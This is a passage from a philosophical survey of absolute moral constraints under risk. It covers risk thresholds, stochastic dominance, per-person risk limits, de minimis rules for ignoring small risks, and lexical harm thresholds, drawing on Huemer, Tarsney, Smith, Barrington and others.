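A risk threshold *t* seems the obvious compromise. If *t* is 1%, the drive to the pharmacy is permissible, but no benefit could justify a 50% risk of killing someone.

In Jackson and Smith's main counterexample, two skiers are heading down a mountain along different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten innocent people unless a marksman shoots him first. The marksman accepts a theory on which he ought to kill deliberate aggressors to save their victims but must never kill someone who poses a threat innocently. He doesn't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing. Suppose each has a 0.9% chance of being innocent, independently of the other.

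With *t* at 1% and a 0.9% chance that each skier is innocent, the marksman ought to shoot the first skier, and he ought to shoot the second. But if he shoots both, the chance that at least one was innocent is 1 − (0.991)², or about 1.8%, which is above the threshold, so he must not shoot both. In general, two independent risks of size *p* combine to 2*p* − *p*², and for any threshold between 0 and 1 there is a *p* just below it for which the combined risk is above it. Lee-Stronach has proved a similar result for fixed limits on other measures of risk.

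Many absolutists, including Anscombe and Nozick, may not accept that killing an innocent threat is always wrong. Huemer therefore prefers the example of criminal trials, since the ban on punishing the innocent is less controversial. A large court system that convicts people without being certain of their guilt will almost inevitably punish some who are innocent. Huemer argues that if it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, it also seems wrong to set up a system that one knows will punish several.

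Thresholds violate a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is appropriate for someone to do A whether or not she does B, and to do B whether or not she does A, then it is appropriate for her to do both. The "whether or not" clauses are needed for cases like Susan's. She works for a bomb squad and can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but cutting both would set it off. The principle doesn't imply that she may cut both, because she may cut each wire only if she leaves the other alone. Unlike Susan's choices, shooting one skier changes neither the effects of shooting the other nor the chance that the other is innocent.

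The problem is reversed when the top-ranked consideration is a reason to act. Suppose a donor with $20,000 can help the poor or support two artists, who each need $10,000 and have a 0.9% chance of producing a masterpiece. With the threshold at 1%, each gift to an artist, considered alone, is a mistake because the money would do more good among the poor. But supporting both artists gives about a 1.8% chance of at least one masterpiece, which no amount of poverty relief can outweigh, so the two gifts together are the best use of the money.

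Thresholds also seem arbitrary. It is hard to see why the limit on the risk of killing someone should be 0.1% and not 0.2% or 0.01%, or why a promise should start to bind someone when the probability that she made it rises from 27% to 28%. Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from the principle of stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. There seems to be no reason to choose a dominated option.

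Tarsney applies this to a man who has tickets to a game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. If he made no promise, going to the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. If he did, keeping the promise is infinitely good and breaking it is infinitely bad. If the probability of a promise is 50%, painting is certain to be worth at least 5, whereas the game has only a 50% chance of that. Each option has a 50% chance of being worth at least 20, and only painting could be infinitely good, so painting dominates. If the probability is 49%, the game is slightly more likely to be worth at least 20, and neither option dominates. Painting therefore dominates only if the probability of a promise is at least 50%.

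This derivation gives no threshold in the standard case, because the alternative there is always worth zero. At any *p* below 1, the option has some chance of being worth *b*, which is more than the alternative can be worth, so the alternative does not dominate it. Tarsney's result depends on counting the fulfilment of an obligation as very good in itself, though a large finite value works as well as an infinite one. He reports that fulfilment need not have positive value if violation has negative value and the agent is also uncertain about the background value of all her options. But then the threshold can fall close to zero, and it rises with the amount of value she gives up by playing safe.

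Tarsney admits that a threshold of one half is too lax for serious vetoes, since no judge should ignore a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent. But dominance sets only a minimum standard, and absolutists may have other reasons to adopt a stricter one.

### Sequences of acts

We can keep both the threshold and Huemer's principle by denying that each act is permissible whatever else the agent does. On this view, *t* limits the total risk of a sequence of acts. The marksman may shoot either skier, but once he has shot one, he must spare the other. The case then resembles that of Susan's two wires and no longer violates the principle. Huemer offers this as an approximation of Patrick Hawley's reply to Jackson and Smith.

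The view has some plausibility for two shots, but Huemer shows that it fails for policies. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 0.001*t*. With *t* at 1%, this means less than 1 in 100,000, which seems more than cautious enough. If each conviction carries almost that much risk, the total risk passes 1% after about 1,000 convictions. After a million, the courts will have punished about ten innocent people on average. Lowering *t* doesn't allow more convictions, because the limit on total risk shrinks along with the risk of each conviction.

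It is also unclear whose acts belong to the sequence. If everyone's acts count, each conviction raises the standard of proof for later trials until courts need near certainty. If only the agent's own acts count, the standard depends on who is on the jury. With *t* at 5%, jurors who had never convicted anyone could convict at a 95% probability of guilt, but jurors who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent would need about 99%. Jurors with different histories might need different standards in the same trial.

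Lee-Stronach describes a similar problem for a society that can secure its future happiness by running a small weekly risk of causing a child to live in torture. If the weekly risk is 0.9% and the limit on total risk is 1%, the society may run the risk for one week and must then stop forever.

Tarsney takes the opposite approach and judges each choice separately. He denies that a combination of choices has its own risk to compare with the threshold. Whether the combination is permissible depends only on its parts, so if the marksman may fire each shot, he may fire both. Tarsney thinks this fits the way deontologists already reason. They would not lie to prevent five other people from lying, or lie now to avoid telling five lies later.

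Jackson and Smith anticipate this move. Suppose the marksman is good enough to kill both skiers with one bullet. That looks like a single act with a 1.8% risk, and it would be odd if he were allowed to shoot them both only by using two bullets. Tarsney answers that the marksman carries out two choices with the single shot. He compares it to pressing a button on a machine that has four. The first button sends a friend a white lie about his haircut, the second steals $1,000 from a corporation for charity, the third does both and the fourth does neither. Pressing the third button takes one movement, but the person pressing it decides two moral questions.

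This answer fails if the marksman can't shoot the skiers separately and must either kill both with one bullet or let all twenty victims die. Because this is a single choice, its risk is 1.8%, and the threshold forbids the shot. If he could also shoot the skiers one at a time, killing both with one bullet would become permissible. Tarsney concedes that this is extremely counterintuitive.

### A limit on the risk to each person

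Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defend the threshold by applying it to each person separately. They hold that an agent must not expose anyone to a risk above *t* of having their rights violated, but her overall chance of violating somebody's rights may exceed *t*. On this view, the skiers' combined risk of 1.8% doesn't matter. The marksman may shoot both, with one bullet or two, because the risk of wronging each skier is only 0.9%. Courts may also keep operating, even though they almost certainly punish some innocent people every year, as long as the risk to each individual is small.

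This reply handles the original examples better than the others, but the same problem returns when both risks fall on one person. If two acts each have an independent 0.9% chance of violating her rights, each is permissible, but doing both is forbidden. Huemer concedes that such cases are rarer, and his main objection is different.

He imagines Joe, a soldier in a just war, who can end it in any of three ways. Each would save many times more lives than it would take. Killing a civilian violates that person's rights, but killing a combatant does not. In this case, *t* is 10%.

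| Tactic | Highest risk to any one person | Expected civilian deaths | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.101 | Forbidden |
| Bomb a building with 500 people in it, either all civilians or all combatants | 10% | 50 | Permitted |
| Let a computer pick one of ten cities, each with a million civilians, and destroy it with a nuclear missile | 10% | 1,000,000 | Permitted |

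Most people would rank the tactics in the order of the table, with the shooting as the least objectionable. But if Joe has to choose between the shooting and the missile, the limit on individual risk requires him to launch the missile. A different threshold wouldn't avoid this problem, because Huemer could adjust the numbers to fit it.

A defender could insist that the computer's lottery does not weaken the complaint of those who die. Contractualists, who test moral rules by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject them, disagree about this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some consider each person's prospects in advance, while others consider what each person ends up with. The second approach rules out the missile, but it also supports the complaint of every innocent prisoner against the courts and of every injured pedestrian against the rule that lets people drive. So a defender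 who rejects the missile on this ground can no longer excuse the courts by citing each defendant's small risk.

In trials, the low probability reflects what the court knows. An innocent defendant knows that he is innocent, and if the court convicts him, his punishment is certain to be unjust. He might reasonably ask why the jury's ignorance should weaken his claim. This objection has less force for the people in Joe's ten cities, who face an actual lottery.

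Sven Ove Hansson (2003) avoids numerical limits. He thinks exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if the exposure belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Roads and courts could meet this condition, while a missile aimed at enemy civilians presumably could not. The condition conflicts with the second premise because it makes a risk's acceptability depend on more than *p* and *b*. But the condition isn't obviously an absolute veto, since advantages to the person at risk can help justify the risk.

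### From a small risk to a certain death

Tarsney argues that every absolutist who allows some risk must draw an implausible line somewhere. He describes a series of cases, each very similar to the one before:

1. An agent runs a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten people for certain.
2. A thousand agents do the same, each with a different target and a different ten people to save. The chance that at least one innocent person dies is about 99.996%.
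3. One agent takes all thousand risks in the course of her life.
4. She takes them all at once by pressing a thousand buttons. (Tarsney makes her an alien with a thousand fingers.)
5. She presses a master button that has the same effect.
6. The master button is the only one, so she makes a single choice.
7. The probabilities are now linked, so that exactly ten of the thousand targets are sure to be innocent.
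8. She knows the names of those ten.

In the last case, she kills ten innocent people for certain in order to save 10,000. An absolute veto on killing the innocent forbids this, so anyone who permits the first case and accepts every step must give up the veto.

The replies start rejecting cases at different points in the series. Someone who forbids all risk rejects the first case. An absolutist who adds up each agent's risks first rejects the third, where one person takes on the risks that a thousand people could take on separately. Tarsney, who judges each choice separately, first rejects the sixth and considers this the least implausible place to stop. A limit of just above 1% on the risk to each person permits every case through the seventh, since each target still has only a 1% chance of being innocent. It forbids the eighth, because the agent is now certain to violate the rights of ten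 people she can name.

Tarsney finds it extremely implausible to stop at the eighth case, since the agent could then act permissibly as long as she took care not to learn whom she was killing. Still, most of us would think much worse of a judge who convicts a defendant she knows is innocent than of one who knows only that some of the many people she has convicted must have been innocent. But an absolute veto requires the difference between knowing and not knowing the victims' names to outweigh any number of lives the agent could save.

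Huemer concludes that the simplest solution is to go back to giving the vetoed event a finite disvalue *D*. If two independent acts each have a probability *p* of causing the event, and the benefits of each exceed *pD*, their combined benefits exceed 2*pD*, so the acts are permissible together as well as separately. *D* can be large enough that only extreme circumstances justify a violation. He doubts there is evidence for anything stronger, although he expects that some deontologists will not be satisfied.

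## Ignoring very small risks of the vetoed event

Some defenders of lexical priority want to keep the veto without forbidding driving. They propose keeping the ranking by pairs but leaving very improbable outcomes out of the calculation. Risks small enough to leave out are usually called "de minimis", or negligible. *Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach 2017) combined lexical priority with the exclusion of de minimis risks, and Martin Smith published a more formal version in the journal *Ergo* in 2025.

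### Dropping and rescaling

Smith's basic rule has five steps.

1. Choose a threshold *t* slightly above zero.
2. List the possible outcomes of each option, with their probabilities.
3. Drop every outcome whose probability is below *t*.
4. Divide the probability of each remaining outcome by the total for that option, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Calculate each option's expected utility as a pair, and choose the option that ranks highest.

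Suppose *t* is 1 in 5 million and the drive to the pharmacy has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone. With every outcome included, the drive scores (−0.00000001, 0). Staying at home leaves the friend with a headache and scores (0, −1), so the driver should stay at home. Under the new rule, she ignores the possibility of a fatal crash. That leaves only a safe trip, whose probability rises to 1, so the drive scores (0, 0), which beats (0, −1). But killing someone for certain still scores (−1, 0), which is worse than any number of headaches.

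In the standard case, the size of *b* therefore makes no difference. If *p* is below *t*, the option scores (0, *b*), and relieving a single headache justifies it. If *p* is at or above *t*, the option scores (−*p*, *b*), and no finite *b* justifies it. The threshold only determines which risks of death the agent takes into account, and headaches never outweigh those risks.

In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) describes an official who ranks public safety above the pleasure passengers take in going faster. If she raises the speed limit, there is a 0.1% chance that the public will be careless, which would reduce safety by 1,000 units. If she keeps the old limit, the chance of carelessness is 45%, but it would reduce safety by only 2 units. The expected losses are 1 and 0.9, so she should keep the old limit. If she ignores the 0.1% chance, raising the limit seems perfectly safe, and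 she should raise it.

Lee-Stronach presents this as a success, but it differs from the drive in an important way. The driver ignores a risk so that a headache can count at all, whereas the official chooses the option with the larger expected loss of safety, even though she ranks safety first. If the units were deaths, she would be choosing a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths over a 45% chance of two.

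Lee-Stronach removes negligible outcomes before setting up the decision problem, whereas Smith keeps them in the model and drops them during the calculation. The difference matters when the agent gets new information. Suppose an option has three possible outcomes, with probabilities 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and the threshold *t* is 0.001. The agent drops the third outcome. If she then learns that the first will not happen, the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.99 and 0.01, so the third is no longer negligible. She can work out that the third outcome now matters only if she kept a record of it.

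### Reasons for ignoring a risk

Lee-Stronach argues that the threshold below which an agent should ignore a risk varies with the context, and that the right threshold is the one with the best expected results if the agent follows it as a rule. An official who investigated every conspiracy theory about public safety would make slower and less accurate decisions. How much she should ignore depends on the stakes, her information, her skill at weighing evidence and the time she has. Since ignoring remote possibilities serves safety itself, Lee-Stronach thinks the official is required to ignore them.

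Lee-Stronach concedes that this argument relies on human limitations. An agent who could easily handle tiny probabilities would have no reason to ignore them, and the original objection would apply to her again. The argument is weak even for the human driver. She already knows roughly how dangerous the drive is, so taking the risk into account takes her no extra effort. In Lee-Stronach's scheme, the lower-ranked value only breaks ties between thresholds. If the higher-ranked value is life, the best threshold for this driver is presumably one that keeps her at home.

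Smith thinks that even an ideal agent may ignore small risks. He requires precautions against loss of life before headaches count, but these precautions need not remove all risk. Someone who treats a trip to the pharmacy as a life-or-death decision overlooks the headache, however well she calculates. Smith permits ignoring the risk but doesn't require it, so the driver may also count it and stay at home.

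Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues instead that our evidence is often too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and that this sometimes justifies rounding their probabilities down to zero. This rationale fits conspiracy theories well, but it fits the drive less well because accident statistics provide a usable estimate. It doesn't apply when the agent knows the exact odds.

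### One outcome or ten

In one of Smith's examples, the agent does know the odds. Her friend has a headache, and she has 10 million pills that all look the same. One is a deadly poison and the rest are painkillers. If she picks one at random, the chance of killing her friend is 1 in 10 million. This is below the threshold of 1 in 5 million, so she may hand over a pill.

Now suppose ten of the pills are poisoned. The total chance of poisoning is 1 in a million, which is above the threshold. But the rule applies to outcomes, which can be counted in several ways.

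| Outcomes on the list | Probability of each poisoning outcome | Score of handing over a pill | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A poisoned pill" and "a painkiller" | 0.000001 | (−0.000001, 0) | Forbidden |
| Ten separate poisoned pills, and "a painkiller" | 0.0000001 | (0, 0) | Permitted |
| All 10 million pills separately | 0.0000001 | Undefined | None |

In the last row, each painkiller is as improbable as each poisoned pill, so the agent has to drop every outcome. The remaining probabilities then add up to zero, so she would have to divide by zero in step 4.

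The same can happen with almost any option. Smith imagines someone who enters a quarantine facility without protection and has an 80% chance of catching the disease within an hour. If we divide the hour into seconds, the chance of infection averages about 1 in 4,500 per second. A visitor who ignored each of these risks would have ignored an 80% risk. Smith proved that if probabilities can be divided without limit, we can always divide an option's outcomes until each has a probability below *t*. Ordinary expected utilities and expected utilities as pairs don't have this problem, because the parts of an outcome together contribute the same amount as the whole.

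*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Stefánsson and Lundgren 2020) argues that any threshold of this kind either would have people ignore risks that nobody should ignore, such as the sure death of a person, or can't be used by people with ordinary abilities and information.

Merging outcomes that are equally bad fixes this case but not others. The ten poisoned pills then count as one outcome, so the agent must not hand over a pill. But suppose the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two, and so on up to ten. These outcomes are not equally bad, so they stay separate and each falls below the threshold. Handing over a pill becomes permissible, even though the expected number of deaths is 5.5 times as high as before.

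Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, gives a similar example in which two military commanders each want to test a missile. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning, and the threshold *t* is 0.3%. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 civilians in it. If Doris's malfunctions, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 civilians or one with 101. Boris must not fire, but Doris may, because her risk is divided into two outcomes with a 0.2% chance each, which is below *t*. Barrington stresses that these are two different situations, each with a suitable list of outcomes, so we can't remove the difference in verdicts by deciding which description of a single situation is correct.

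Lee-Stronach answers that a moral theory must specify which differences between outcomes matter. If children are in more danger at weekends, fairness may require the official to consider weekends separately. For a nuclear disaster that threatens everyone equally, she may care only about the total probability. This seems right for the ten pills, which all threaten the same friend. A theory in which all that matters is whether civilians die could treat Boris and Doris alike.

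Merging the bad outcomes is not enough, because the good ones can be divided too. A third commander, Morris, has a missile with slightly less than a 0.3% chance of malfunctioning, so he may fire it. Suppose that a successful test would also win him one of 1,000 different prizes, chosen by lottery. Each successful outcome then has a probability of about 0.1%, so he must ignore them all. If he lowers *t* enough to count them, he must also count the malfunction, so the offer of a prize makes the test impermissible.

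### Comparing outcomes with the likeliest one

Lee-Stronach proposes a relative threshold, under which the agent ignores an outcome only if it is much less likely than the most likely one. With the threshold at odds of 1 to 99, the official can ignore a 0.1% chance of carelessness because the alternative has a probability of 99.9%. The agent never ignores the most likely outcome, so the calculation is always defined.

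This rule's result still depends on how we divide the outcomes. Suppose the agent with ten poisoned pills ignores any outcome less than a five-millionth as likely as the most likely one. If she lists only "a poisoned pill" and "a painkiller", the poison is about a millionth as likely as the painkiller, so it counts. If she lists each poisoned pill separately but keeps the painkillers together, each poisoned pill is about a ten-millionth as likely as a painkiller, so she ignores them all. If she lists every pill separately, they are all equally likely, and the poison counts again.

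She could even make her friend's death look certain. Suppose she keeps "a poisoned pill" as one outcome and divides the outcome for each painkiller into a million equally likely parts, for instance by the exact moment her friend swallows it. Each part has a probability of 1 in 10 trillion, a ten-millionth of the probability of the poison. She then drops all the good outcomes, leaving only the poison. Smith proves that such a division exists for any outcome with positive probability, again provided that probabilities can be divided without limit.

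### Risk as abnormality

Smith observes that the rule uses probability both to decide which outcomes to drop and to weight the rest. His own solution keeps probability for the weights but decides which outcomes to drop by their abnormality, meaning how much explanation an outcome would need, given the agent's evidence.

If a sober driver with a well-maintained car kills someone on a short trip, there must be some explanation, such as failed brakes or somebody running into the road. But if the agent picks a pill at random and it turns out to be poisoned, no special explanation is needed, because she could just as easily have picked that pill as any other.

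Smith gives the most normal possibilities a degree of abnormality of 0, the next most normal a degree of 1, and so on, with infinity for the impossible. The agent drops outcomes whose degree is above a threshold. Degrees of abnormality combine by a minimum rule:

ab(X or Y) = the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y).

Explaining "X or Y" takes no more than explaining whichever of the two needs less explanation, because "X or Y" can come true only through X or Y.

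In the pill example, the agent is certain to pick some pill, so "pill 1 or pill 2 or … or pill 10,000,000" has degree 0. No pill is more abnormal than another, so they all have the same degree, which must be 0 by the minimum rule. The agent therefore can't drop any of them, however she divides the outcomes. With ten poisoned pills in the pile, handing one over scores (−0.000001, 0), so she must not do it. The same reasoning rules out dropping any second of the hour in quarantine or any of Morris's prizes. It also gives the same result for Boris and Doris, as long as hitting any of the buildings would be equally abnormal.

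At least one outcome of every option has degree 0, so the calculation is always defined. Dividing outcomes can still change the result. Suppose the threshold is 2, and "someone dies on the drive" covers a brake failure of degree 2 and a fainting fit of degree 3. As a single outcome, it has degree 2 and counts in full. If we divide it, the brake failure counts and the fainting fit doesn't. But Smith proves that once every outcome contains only possibilities of equal abnormality, dividing outcomes further doesn't change the result.

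This also gives Smith a reply to the argument that everyday risks, such as crossing a street to pick up dropped money, support continuity. A fatal accident while crossing would need explaining, but drawing the losing ticket in a lottery for one's life would not. Someone can therefore, without inconsistency, cross the street for the money but refuse to enter the lottery for the same amount, even if the lottery is no more likely to kill her.

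The drawback is that a very small probability doesn't exempt a risk from the veto if the outcome would be normal. Smith accepts that the agent must not hand over a pill from a pile that contains any poison, however large the pile is. With one poisoned pill in a trillion, taking a pill would be 10,000 times safer than the drive to the pharmacy, but Smith's rule permits the drive and forbids the pill. The rule would still forbid the pill if it could cure a million headaches. For risks that work like lotteries, the veto again covers every probability above zero.

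The opposite case is an outcome that is abnormal but likely. Smith finds this possibility troubling and leaves a full treatment for later. Such cases are easy to construct with the minimum rule. Suppose planners expect people to make 100 million short trips on a new road, each with an independent 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone. The chance of at least one death is about 63%. But under the minimum rule, a death on at least one trip is as abnormal as the least abnormal of the individual deaths. So if each driver may ignore her own risk of killing someone, the planners may ignore the 63% chance that someone dies.

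Smith suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high, and notes that the agent is never obliged to ignore a risk. But here a threshold strict enough to count the deaths on the road would also count the death on a single trip, because both have the same degree, so the planners and the drivers would need different thresholds. Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson have also criticised Smith's account on the grounds that risks add up. Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, replies that reinterpreting maximal risk can avoid their criticisms "to an extent".

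Lundgren and Stefánsson object that the most severe outcomes may also be the most abnormal, such as extreme levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in building materials. Smith replies in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* ("normic" is his term for risk measured by abnormality) that abnormality depends on the evidence. If all we know is that building materials release little radon on average, a high level in one sample needs no special explanation, so we can't ignore that possibility. A high level would need special explanation if thorough tests had found nothing.

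Smith agrees that his theory lets people ignore some catastrophes and thinks it should. He imagines someone choosing between two grocery shops. The route to one runs closer to some diplomatic buildings, which slightly raises the chance that she hits an envoy's car, wrecks urgent negotiations and starts a nuclear war. If she takes this possibility into account, it could easily outweigh the prices and the distance, which should decide her choice.

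### Differences between ignored outcomes

Two of Barrington's other objections concern what an agent loses by ignoring an outcome, no matter how the agent divides the possibilities. In one, a clinician ignores risks below 1 in 500,000. Each dose of a vaccine has a 1 in 100 million chance of being defective and killing the patient. Out of curiosity, she has mixed a chemical into one dose, which turned it pink and multiplied its risk by 100, to 1 in 1 million. Both risks are below her threshold, so she regards the pink dose and an ordinary one as equally good.

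The other involves two brain implants for severe depression. Each has a 49.9% chance of curing the patient and a 49.9% chance of doing nothing, depending on her genes. Each also has a 0.2% chance of malfunctioning and paralysing her from the waist down, in which case only the second would still cure her depression. A surgeon who ignores the 0.2% has no reason to prefer the second.

Smith proposed a remedy for ties like these in reply to another objection from Lundgren and Stefánsson. If options tie after the agent has dropped the negligible outcomes, she should choose the one with the highest expected utility, counting every outcome. The clinician then chooses the ordinary dose and the surgeon chooses the second implant. But this works only for exact ties. If the pink dose also spared the patient a sore arm, it would come out ahead before the tie-breaker applied, and the clinician could give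 it to her even though it is deadlier.

On Smith's measure of abnormality, however, the clinician can't ignore either risk if vaccine doses are defective at random, because giving one is like picking a pill from the pile. She should then prefer the ordinary dose to the pink one, but she must not give the vaccine at all if it prevents only a minor illness.

### A threshold without ignoring anything

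Tarsney's principle of stochastic dominance, which compares how likely each option is to reach each level of value, also handles both of Barrington's cases without requiring anyone to ignore an outcome.

Tarsney illustrates this with two tickets for the toss of a fair coin. One pays $1 on heads, the other pays $2 on tails, and otherwise they pay nothing. The tails ticket dominates because both tickets have a 1/2 chance of paying at least $1, but only the tails ticket has any chance of paying $2. It dominates even though the heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads.

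The second implant dominates the first in the same way, though each would work better for some patients. The ordinary vaccine dominates the pink dose because it is more likely to leave the patient alive and protected. How we divide the outcomes doesn't matter either, because dominance depends only on total probabilities, and ten equally bad outcomes have the same total probability as one outcome that combines them.

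Tarsney's threshold of one half changes if the man who may have promised to help Petunia paint her house is also unsure how much he would enjoy the game. Suppose the game is worth 20 if his team wins, which has a 2/3 chance, and −10 if it loses. Painting is still worth 5 if he made no promise. If *q* is the probability that he made the promise, painting has probability *q* of being worth at least 20, because keeping a promise counts as better than any game. The game has probability (2/3)(1 − *q*) of being worth at least 20. These probabilities are equal when *q* is 0.4, so painting dominates when *q* is at least 0.4.

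Unlike the 1 in 5 million threshold for the drive, this threshold has a justification. But it can't replace the earlier one, because dominance gives no threshold in the standard case. On its own, dominance would allow someone to run a 99% risk of killing a person to cure one headache. Tarsney still tentatively holds that rationality requires only rejecting dominated options.

### Moving the threshold

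Defenders of ignoring small risks could instead adjust the threshold to the options available. For instance, the clinician could set the threshold at 1 in 50 million, between the risks of the ordinary vaccine and the pink dose, so that she prefers the ordinary vaccine. But suppose a safer vaccine then arrives, with a 1 in a billion chance of being defective. To prefer it to the ordinary one, she has to lower the threshold below 1 in 100 million. The ordinary vaccine's risk now counts, so she would rather leave the patient unvaccinated than use it, though she preferred using it before the safer vaccine arrived. Barrington objects that a new option should not reverse her preference between two old ones.

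She could also use different thresholds for different acts, which seems attractive when the stakes differ. A driver who ignores the risk of hitting someone should still refuse to drive a car that would set off the world's nuclear weapons if it hit someone. But Barrington gives an example where no threshold gives the right answer.

You have promised not to play the trumpet when your housemate Leonard is at home. He sleeps at home on one random night a year, so the chance that he is there tonight is 1 in 365. If your threshold for ignoring a risk is 1 in 350, you may play. Your friend Jimmy, a reliable billionaire, then offers you a bet. He will pay you $1 billion if Leonard is at home tonight, and otherwise you owe him a cent. The bet is worth about $2.7 million on average, but if you ignore the possibility that Leonard is at home, it looks like a certain loss of one cent.

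You could take that possibility into account for the bet and ignore it for the trumpet. But suppose Jimmy offers you a gold trumpet and a silver one, and playing the gold one means accepting the bet. Since playing is permissible and the bet is excellent, you should play the gold trumpet. If you ignore the chance that Leonard is at home, the gold trumpet costs you a cent and the silver one is better. If you take that chance into account, the gold trumpet carries a risk of breaking your promise, which no amount of money can outweigh, and it would be better not to play at all.

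Barrington suggests excluding options instead of outcomes. The agent first rules out any option whose total probability of violating the duty is too high. She then compares the remaining options by expected value, counting every outcome. If a 1 in 365 risk of breaking the promise is acceptable, you may play, and the billion dollars counts in favour of the gold trumpet. The clinician chooses the safest vaccine, and Boris and Doris get the same answer because their missiles are equally likely to kill civilians.

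Jackson and Smith used the two skiers to argue against this kind of threshold, a limit on an option's total risk, so Barrington's suggestion needs an answer to the problem of repeated risks. The suggestion also changes the answer to the question about *b*. Above the limit, no finite benefit is enough. Below it, violating the duty has a finite disvalue *D*, so the benefit must be larger than *pD*/*u*, and relieving one headache may no longer be enough.

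## Drawing the line between vetoed and ordinary harms

The rules for ignoring small risks assume that we can recognise a vetoed event. This is usually easy with killing, since a person is either dead or alive, but pain comes in degrees. If no number of mild headaches could justify torturing someone, the veto needs a harm threshold, the severity at which a harm begins to count as a vetoed event. Wherever the threshold lies, two nearly identical pains can fall on either side of it. Relieving enough headaches could then justify inflicting the lesser pain but never the greater one.

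### From torture to a headache in small steps

Imagine a series of 100 pains, each lasting a day. Pain 1 is a mild headache, pain 100 is torture, and each pain is slightly worse than the one before. A proof by Arrhenius and Rabinowicz in *Millian Superiorities* implies that a veto on torture creates a sudden jump somewhere in this series. They state it for goods, but Knutsson shows that it works for harms too.

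Harm A strongly outranks harm B if a single A is worse than any number of Bs, and weakly outranks it if enough As together are worse than any number of Bs. For goods, these relations are usually called strong and weak superiority.

The proof assumes that comparisons between collections of harms are transitive and complete. Take any three harms A, B and C.

1. Suppose A weakly outranks C. Then some number of As, say a thousand, is worse than any number of Cs.
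2. Suppose A does not weakly outrank B. Then a thousand As are not worse than every number of Bs. There is some number of Bs, say a million, that they are not worse than.
3. By completeness, a million Bs are at least as bad as a thousand As.
4. By transitivity, a million Bs are worse than any number of Cs. So B weakly outranks C.

So whenever A weakly outranks C, either A weakly outranks B or B weakly outranks C. If pain 100 weakly outranks pain 1 but not pain 99, then pain 99 must weakly outrank pain 1. We can repeat the argument with pains 99, 98 and 1, and so on down, until we find a pain that weakly outranks the one just below it. If we find none before pain 2, then pain 2 must weakly outrank pain 1. If the pain we find is 41, for example, enough days of pain 41 would be worse than any number of days of pain 40, although the two feel almost the same.

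Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin deny that "better than" is transitive, which blocks the proof but exposes them to money pumps. Giving up completeness still leaves a weaker result, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove from transitivity alone in *Value Superiority* (2015). At some point in the series, no number of days of the milder pain is worse than a certain number of days of the pain just above it.

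### One instance or many

The proof leaves open whether a single day of pain 41 is worse than any number of days of pain 40. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that it need not be, even if a single day of torture is worse than any number of headaches. In their example, adapted to harms, the first instance of harm A has a badness of 5, the first of B has 3 and the first of C has 2. Each further instance of the same harm adds half as much as the one before.

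| Harm | One instance | Two instances | Three instances | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One A is worse than any number of Cs, whose total never reaches 4. But three Bs are worse than one A, and three Cs are worse than one B, so neither A nor B strongly outranks the harm just below it. There is still a weak jump from B to A, because two As are worse than any number of Bs.

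The example works only because extra instances count for less and less. In *Totalism Without Repugnance*, Nebel objects that the importance of helping someone would then depend on how many people on distant planets already have the same benefit. He prefers to keep separability, the principle that adding the same people to two populations doesn't change how the populations compare. Under a similar condition for harms, replacing any harm in a collection with one at least as bad makes the collection at least as bad as before. The ranking by pairs satisfies this condition.

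Separability also removes the difference between weak and strong outranking. Karsten Jensen proved this from a strong form of the condition, and *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* (Cato 2026) showed that the weaker form just described is enough. To see why, suppose that a million headaches are at least as bad as one death. In a massacre of a thousand people, we can replace each death in turn with a million headaches. No replacement makes things less bad, so a billion headaches are at least as bad as the massacre.

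This rules out the seemingly moderate view that enough headaches can outweigh one death but no number can outweigh a massacre. Anyone who holds that view has to let each headache's importance depend on the other headaches, or give up transitivity or completeness. Cato's result also makes the jump in the series of pains more extreme. If separability holds, a single day of some pain in the series is worse than any number of days of the next milder pain.

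### Changes of kind

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz disagree about what to conclude from their proof. According to Knutsson, Arrhenius finds it implausible that a harm could weakly outrank one that is only marginally less bad, while Rabinowicz is not worried by this. One can defend weak outranking by saying that pain 41 is only slightly worse than pain 40, and that the difference shows up only in large numbers. Someone who ranks by pairs can't use this defence, because she holds that a single day of pain 41 is worse than any number of days of pain 40.

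She could instead deny that every step in the series is small. Knutsson reports Erik Carlson's objection that calling each difference marginal begs the question against her. Perhaps at some point the harm changes in kind. Justin Klocksiem, for example, draws the line between discomfort and pain. He counts a hangnail or a mosquito bite as discomfort, and a skinned knee or a badly yanked hangnail as pain. He thinks no amount of discomfort is as bad as a long enough episode of pain.

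In *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, Thornley answers this by describing the steps without saying how bad they are. For example, two lives might be identical except that one contains an extra second of pain. A defender can insist that this second makes an enormous difference in value, but must then explain why it matters so much more than the seconds before it.

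A change of kind is easier to defend for some goods than for pain. Nebel suggests that what matters most about a life might be whether it has any meaning or autonomy at all, even though both come in degrees. James Griffin gave special weight to a combination of goods that includes satisfying relationships, an appreciation of beauty and the chance to accomplish something. Losing one of these goods altogether might matter a great deal, even if it happens gradually. But a slightly milder pain doesn't obviously lack anything comparable.

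### The precautionary principle

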